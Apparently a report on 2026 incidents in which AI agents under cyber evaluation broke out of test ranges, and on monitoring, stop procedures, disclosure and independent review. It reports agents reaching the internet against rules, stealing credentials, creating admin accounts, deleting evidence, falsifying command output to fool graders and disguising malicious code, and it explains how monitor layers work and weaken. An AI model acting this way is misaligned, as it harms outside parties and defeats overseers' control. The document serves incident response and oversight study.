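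Live monitoring can either alert a person or hold an action until something has checked it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode called auto-review that holds actions requiring extra permissions. Another model examines each request first, then blocks it or asks the user. The agents in the Hugging Face incident in July ran without auto-review, but in preliminary experiments OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested from the incident.

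The main drawback of blocking is false alarms. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and the monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions, the chance of at least one needless interruption is about 63% (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). Over 122 such runs, the monitor would raise about 122 false alarms. AISI's July evaluation had 19 real violations, so even if the monitor caught all of them, about 87% of its alarms would be false.

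Developers monitor in stages, using a check that takes little compute on everything and more compute-intensive checks on whatever looks suspicious. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the tool use, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: the detectors, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

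OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, monitoring an $85 attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $17, which is cheap compared with an investigation lasting months. But an outside tester usually can't reproduce the first layer, because the developer hosts the model and the tester receives only its text.

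By 1 October, AISI had live monitoring in place that is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Blocking is especially important for AISI because its staff can still grant agents internet access when they can justify it. If an alert comes too late, an agent with that access may damage servers belonging to people outside the test, rather than only the testers' own.

### Two response records

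The timeline below uses UTC and draws on the two organisations' own reports.

| Date in 2026 | Organisation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
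| 4–5 July | OpenAI | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity. A second alert leads staff to find the break-in and take the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company discloses an attack by unknown intruders |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A third alert arrives at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
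| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff connect their agents to the attack and tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company tells the public |
| 25 July | AISI | Unsanctioned actions begin |
| 28 July | AISI | General security monitoring raises an alert. Staff stop all the runs within an hour |

The delays work out as follows:

| Delay | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| From the first security alert to ending the evaluation | 22 days, with a short pause before 7 July | Under 1 hour |
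| From the first attack on an outside system to the alert that ended the evaluation | 10 days | Up to 3 days |
| From that alert to stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Under 1 hour |

OpenAI's ten-day period begins on 9 July, when agents broke into a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Two days later, the agents ran commands at Hugging Face.

On 27 June, OpenAI detected a machine probing the network but didn't stop the run. The responders established that agents in the evaluation were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way further into the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have assumed that this behaviour was normal in a hacking test.

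What they had learned also failed to reach the leaders who handled the outage in early July. Those leaders missed the importance of the message board, which on-call staff had identified more than a week before. They had a repaired service and an explanation for the outage, but restarting on 7 July would have looked reckless if they had known why the message board mattered.

After the restart, the problem was slow detection. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the alert that ended the evaluation came eleven and a half days later. OpenAI had a chance to detect this on 9 July, when its network controls refused one agent's attempt to connect to the internet. A refused connection is a good alarm in an environment where no agent should be connecting to anything outside, because it has few innocent explanations and is very easy to record.

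The response on 19 July was also slow. Between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents read the 956 stored secrets (14:43), took over the machine that hosted Artifactory (15:59) and created a new administrator account (16:48). The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If OpenAI's staff had matched AISI's one-hour response, they would have ended the runs shortly after 13:00, before any of these events.

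The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. AISI had a single evaluation of 122 runs to check, and its alert identified one testing system. The team that ran the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and its alert was about unusual account activity that staff first had to connect to an evaluation.

Weekend timing may have mattered too. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, Artifactory failed on Saturday 4 July, a public holiday in the United States, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. The 19 July alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. AISI's agents first went out of scope on a Saturday, and staff found out on Tuesday. Neither organisation blames staffing, and agents under test work every day of the week, so some of this is coincidence. Still, tests that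 run over a weekend need people available to stop them.

### The alarm that OpenAI could have had

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by the time of its August report would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

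Monitoring the agents' reasoning would plausibly have revealed their aims, which network data could not show, because the agents were often frank. OpenAI found that when they tried to hide cheating from the automatic graders, they described the deception very openly in their reasoning.

The claim deserves some caution, however, because OpenAI expanded and revised the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and a monitor tends to do well on the case that shaped it. "More than a day before" also means that the page could have come as late as 10 July, when agents had already been on the internet for two days. Somebody would still have had to act on the page, and OpenAI had two weeks to act on the alert of 27 June.

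### How fast a stop can be

OpenAI has since set time limits for most of the response. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

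OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The need for such a system became clear in July. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of models behind the intrusion, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use.

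If each step takes as long as the targets allow, the whole sequence takes just over an hour, and the 35 seconds hardly matter. A capable agent can do a lot in an hour. On 19 July, agents took 76 minutes to go from reading OpenAI's stored secrets to controlling the host machine.

Some stops therefore have to be automatic. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now halts work automatically when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Training takes place offline, so any contact is a fault. If a tester allows some internet access, contact alone doesn't show a fault, and the tester has to rely on a monitor that can distinguish access within the test's scope from access outside it.

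Automatic stops can also fail, as OpenAI's did on 20 September. OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. Stopping the output is the right default because a false stop wastes only some computing time. A shutdown that works on ten agents may not work on ten thousand, so testers should still rehearse a stop on a full-sized evaluation.

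Stopping the model leaves in place whatever the agents have already built. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A stop procedure therefore has to isolate the machines, cancel every credential the agents could have seen and remove what they left on other people's services.

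### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

The person on call should be able to stop a run alone, without asking the team running the evaluation. That team wants its results, often before a release date, and is used to seeing its agents do alarming things. A mistaken stop may waste a few hours and some tokens. At OpenAI, paged responders can now end the experiments concerned, and the company is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

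Restarting a run should be harder than stopping one. OpenAI's August plan lists approving a restart among the decisions that need a clear owner, along with isolating systems, imposing containment measures and notifying affected parties, but it doesn't say who that owner is. A sensible choice would be a senior person outside the evaluation team who has read the responders' notes as well as the summary, because on 7 July the message board was recorded in the notes.

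When a contractor runs the range, both the contractor and the developer need a way to stop a test. The contractor can shut down the machines, and the developer can cut off the model, which ends the agent's activity even when no contractor staff are on duty. Each also needs a phone number for the other that someone will answer at any time, including weekends.

### Evidence to preserve

Staff trying to stop an intrusion want to delete material, much of which investigators will need later. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face partly because its responders had kept copies of files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had come across the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. Without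 the files, the two companies might have kept investigating the same attack separately.

Testers should preserve at least:

- complete transcripts, with the agent's reasoning, commands and results, all with times in one time zone;
- network and login records, stored where no agent can write;
- copies of affected machines and shared storage, made before anyone rebuilds them;
- the exact model version, prompt, scope and network settings;
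- copies of accounts, messages and code that the agent left on outside services, made before removal;
- a record of who received each alert, what they decided and why.

Agents can destroy evidence as well. On 19 July, 26 minutes before staff began stopping the runs, some agents deleted containers and storage they had created. Models in the Hugging Face incident also sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to fool the graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

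Saved runs also help testers investigate why a model behaved as it did. AISI's October experiments on why Mythos 5 kept attacking started from the summary the agent had written just before its malicious change. If AISI had kept only the final result, it could not have tested whether better information would have stopped the agent.

These records may contain working passwords as well as attack methods, so they belong in separate storage with few readers.

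### Relying on monitors less

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening. Testers should therefore expect a monitor that worked on an earlier model to miss more on a newer one.

When models write down less of their reasoning, monitoring can miss far more violations, even with several monitors. Suppose one monitor reads reasoning and catches 80% of violations, another reads actions and catches 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the first catches only 40% because of this change, they miss 18%, three times as many. The decline would be hard to notice, because fewer alerts look like better behaviour.

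Testers can measure how well a monitor works by inserting known violations into recorded runs and counting how many it catches, then repeating this for each new model. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has people try to get past the monitors. It also wants to avoid giving agents an incentive to hide. If developers penalize a model during training whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to behave better or to keep its plans out of the text it writes.

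A monitor's high catch rate is a poor reason to loosen isolation, because a network block doesn't depend on what a model writes or how well another model reads it. Monitoring is most useful for showing that a block has failed or that an agent is trying to get around it.

### Who was told, and when

OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the first flaw on 6 July, the day after its staff discovered the break-in. It first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it got in touch again, this time about the credentials it had found, and told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own agents were probably involved. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

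OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but most of the delay came before that, and Hugging Face lost a chance to defend itself. A Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data about 19 hours after an agent posted the 14 working credentials to the message board on 10 July. If someone at OpenAI had been reading the board and had called Hugging Face that morning, Hugging Face could have cancelled all 14.

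AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report in August, and the two worked together to tell the GitHub users the agent had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Its public summary gives no dates for these messages. The messages mattered most to the maintainers, who had been arguing with invented people and might still have had the agent's files on their computers.

Unlike the public, an affected organisation needs to know when the agent was active, which accounts and addresses it used, what it copied or changed, and which passwords to replace. Testers can send this information within hours, long before they understand why the agent acted as it did. Waiting for a full explanation mainly protects the tester, especially when the victim hasn't noticed the break-in, as happened with two of the organisations that Claude models broke into.

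### Legal duties to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to tell a government. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. It is less clear how the duty applies to a prototype that its developer never meant to put on the market, such as the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

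California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce it. The break-in at Hugging Face may well have fallen outside every category.

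Data protection law is stricter about time. In the EU and Britain, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If an agent steals a company's customer records during a test, this duty falls on the company, which may not know about the theft until the tester reports it.

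All of these time limits start when an organisation learns of the problem. A developer whose monitors miss an intrusion for ten days breaks no reporting deadline in that time, while one with good monitors has to report almost at once. Reporting rules therefore do little to encourage monitoring unless another rule requires it.

The AI Kill Switch Act has an exemption for structured testing. Some exemption is reasonable, because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and shouldn't have to treat every success on a closed range as an emergency. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Irregular's ranges exposed all began in structured tests. The exemption should end when an agent's actions reach a system whose owner never agreed to take part in the test.

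## Independent review of the test and its environment

OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Irregular each published an account of what went wrong in their own tests in the summer of 2026. All four had the logs, but also an interest in protecting their reputations. A third-party evaluator, a body outside the developer, can check such accounts if it has access to the evidence and is allowed to publish its findings.

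Outsiders can run their own tests of a model, review the tests a developer has run, or investigate an incident. Each job calls for different access:

| Job | Access to the model | Information | Time | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | A near-final version with its filters off | The tools and settings of the planned product, and the developer's own results | Several weeks before release | Scores, with the limits of the test |
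| Reviewing the developer's tests | Enough to rerun a sample | Methods and full transcripts, including runs the developer left out | Long enough to ask for missing evidence and read it | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion |
| Investigating an incident | The models involved, to repeat what happened | Original logs, network settings and interviews with staff | No fixed end date | Findings about the safeguards as well as the agents |

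Measuring a model's capabilities and checking the test environment are separate jobs, and doing one well does not replace the other. For example, an accurate hacking score from AISI could not have shown that Irregular's ranges were open to the internet.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and time to work on it. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Turning the filters off doesn't change the category, so AISI's July runs count as black-box tests. With grey-box access, the evaluator also gets a limited view of the model's internals and can train it further on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's internal states.

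The researchers combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

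Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code doesn't specify what any of these standards requires, but Charnock and colleagues believe their levels of access correspond to the three.

More access reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that a test misses. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 500 answers has about a 39% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>). An evaluator with access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to write each piece of text, can estimate the likelihood of that answer without having to see it. Log-probabilities probably help less with hacking agents, whose success depends on thousands of steps and on how other computers respond. Further training is likely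 to be more useful for testing these agents, because it brings out abilities that prompts alone may not.

Evaluators with more time and information report fewer false positives, where they overestimate a model's abilities, mainly because they can rerun tests that gave surprising results and find the cause.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Anthropic gave outside evaluators only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In 2024, AISI expected even its quickest automated tests to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its deepest assessments several weeks. Deeper access can't fully make up for a short deadline, since evaluators need time to use it. Long tests also have a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release.

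Independent reviewers sometimes receive very little information. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation was better than nothing, but METR could not use it to find an error in OpenAI's tests.

The scheme was designed for judging models and needs an addition for judging test environments. Its categories of information (training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures) do not specifically include the network on which the developer runs its tests. To find the faults behind the summer's incidents, a reviewer would also have needed the firewall rules, a list of shared services and working credentials, and permission to try connections from inside the range.

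### The security risks of more access

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, which competitors would like to know. Leaked notes on how to get past a safeguard would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered model for a real cyberattack, and an evaluator who works with several developers might accidentally carry trade secrets between them.

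Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. The stolen key worked only for public models, but a key to an unreleased model with its filters off would have been far more dangerous.

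Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire, and the developer can log everything they open. These measures help protect against people who leak, steal or misuse a model, but they don't contain the agent. An evaluator who receives an unfiltered model therefore needs a secure range as well as trustworthy employees.

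### The inquiry at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate its agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total, finishing on 16 August.

The extra visits gave Wijk and colleagues more evidence. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents attacked, but not how many other agents took no part. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 after duplicates were removed. The investigators learned only on that visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

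They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents already had a general way to produce the flags that proved success, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Removing published solutions from the internet would therefore not have removed their reason to attack.

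#### How reliable the transcripts were

The investigators checked the record by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, and they estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. Agents also communicated through other services that the message-board data did not cover.

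In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the output of a command. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that no attempt it observed changed its logs, because a log can accurately record falsified output. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Subtler ones would be harder to find, and the investigators' automated search missed at least one agent that had falsified output.

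The message-board data has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.

#### Using AI to investigate AI

A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours to read, and many were several times longer. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this reliance could weaken the investigation.

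The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent under review submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, the model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive.

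GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company would not have had this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its unredacted transcripts to a competitor. Running a downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers might have provided a second opinion without sharing the transcripts.

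The investigators had less access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant they had to rely on existing records and could not run the model again to see what would have changed its behaviour.

#### What OpenAI left out of the inquiry

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the formal period began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI told them it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face was that day.

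Those dates make sense for studying the attack itself, but they leave out much of what an outsider would want to know about the environment. The review covered neither the message boards that agents had used in training since May nor the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs.

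Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. Their inquiry therefore provides no support for OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, or for its finding that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The investigators thought the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

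OpenAI calls the inquiry independent and treats it as one part of a wider review. It used the inquiry's findings in its own analysis, alongside the work of advisers such as CrowdStrike. The advisers may have covered some of the excluded topics, but they report to OpenAI, whereas the investigators published their own conclusions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. To protect its intellectual property, it limited the published report to 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a body with a legal right to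 the evidence would have had less reason for this concern.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The report divides this argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. One of the two main models it covers is Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI.

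In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if nothing else gets worse.

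They also judged the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

In this light review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the written argument, so they could point out weak reasoning but could not check the logs behind it. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had reached a similar verdict on a different risk, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research.

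On 15 October, Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

METR published two reports from a high-access assessment on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

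| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | The developer's rights over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry at OpenAI, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board; interviews with nine researchers | Redact non-public information | Raw reasoning beyond 30 excerpts, and some details about the main model |
| Review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
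| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic did not use its veto, although that sounds like the worst of these terms. The wider access in November let METR reach a better-informed judgement, but it meant that readers saw less of the evidence behind it. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them.

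### Government evaluators

A government evaluator can draw on knowledge that a nonprofit usually lacks. AISI has noted that determining how an AI model might contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about the attackers. Government staff with security clearance can use this information to choose realistic tests, but they may not be able to publish the tests or explain why they chose them.

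Like other outside testers, AISI and its US counterpart depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. Because a developer can shut them out next time, they have some reason to be tactful. The investigators at OpenAI described this pressure. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

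Onwurah's letter also concerned a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public body that funds research. Its chair had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair. ARIA is separate from AISI, but the case shows that public funding alone doesn't make an organisation independent of AI companies.

AISI's July incident shows that a state evaluator also needs someone to check its test range. AISI investigated itself first and published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. METR planned a review but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, two months after AISI resumed most of its evaluations.

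This review should be easier than the one at OpenAI. Only ten of AISI's runs contained unsanctioned actions, so people could read the important transcripts closely instead of relying on AI summaries. But METR now has staff working inside Anthropic, whose model was involved in nine of those ten runs. METR should explain how it kept the review separate from its work at Anthropic.

### Criteria for independence

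There is no shared standard for who counts as an independent evaluator, but evaluators and developers have published parts of one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models. It also says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

| Criterion | Published standard | What happened in 2026 |
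|---|---|---|
| Funding | Anthropic: no equity and no financial dependence | METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 of API credits |
| Choice of scope | AISI: evaluators gain legitimacy by choosing which risks to test | OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry and added one of its seven questions |
| Publication | METR: the right to disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions | Anthropic held a veto over METR's October review but only redaction rights in November |
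| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic: no operational dependence | METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies |

A developer can meet the funding criterion fairly easily. The OpenAI credits paid for analysis of OpenAI's own data and could not serve as income, so they are a smaller concern than a fee. Irregular's position is more awkward because it tests models made by its own customers.

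Scope is harder to protect, because a developer that chooses the questions can keep an evaluator away from its weakest safeguards without editing the final report. Readers can't see this influence unless the evaluator lists the topics it wanted to cover but could not. Wijk and colleagues did so by comparing OpenAI's terms with METR's earlier proposal for investigating such incidents. The terms left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

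*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and its ties to the company would disqualify an accountant from doing an audit. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. METR has still called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, although outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been harsher without these ties. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. This objection is harder to answer because METR cannot solve the problem by changing its own conduct. Only a law, or a contract that is costly to break, would give it access that a developer could not take away after a bad review.

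Developers have a reasonable case for withholding some details from the public. Anthropic argues that some would help malicious actors and that others, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions without it. In cyber testing, the case for withholding is strong for unfixed software flaws and detailed plans of a network's defences. It is much weaker for the number of affected runs, the date staff first received an alert, or the list of topics that an inquiry could not cover, none of which would help an attacker.

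Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, doubts that evaluators are ready to audit much of what developers claim. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

An inspector can check a test environment by trying to disprove the developer's claim that none of its machines can reach the internet. None of the three projects in METR's table of its 2026 work included such an inspection. An inspector could publish the date, the connections tried and the number that succeeded without revealing how the network is built.
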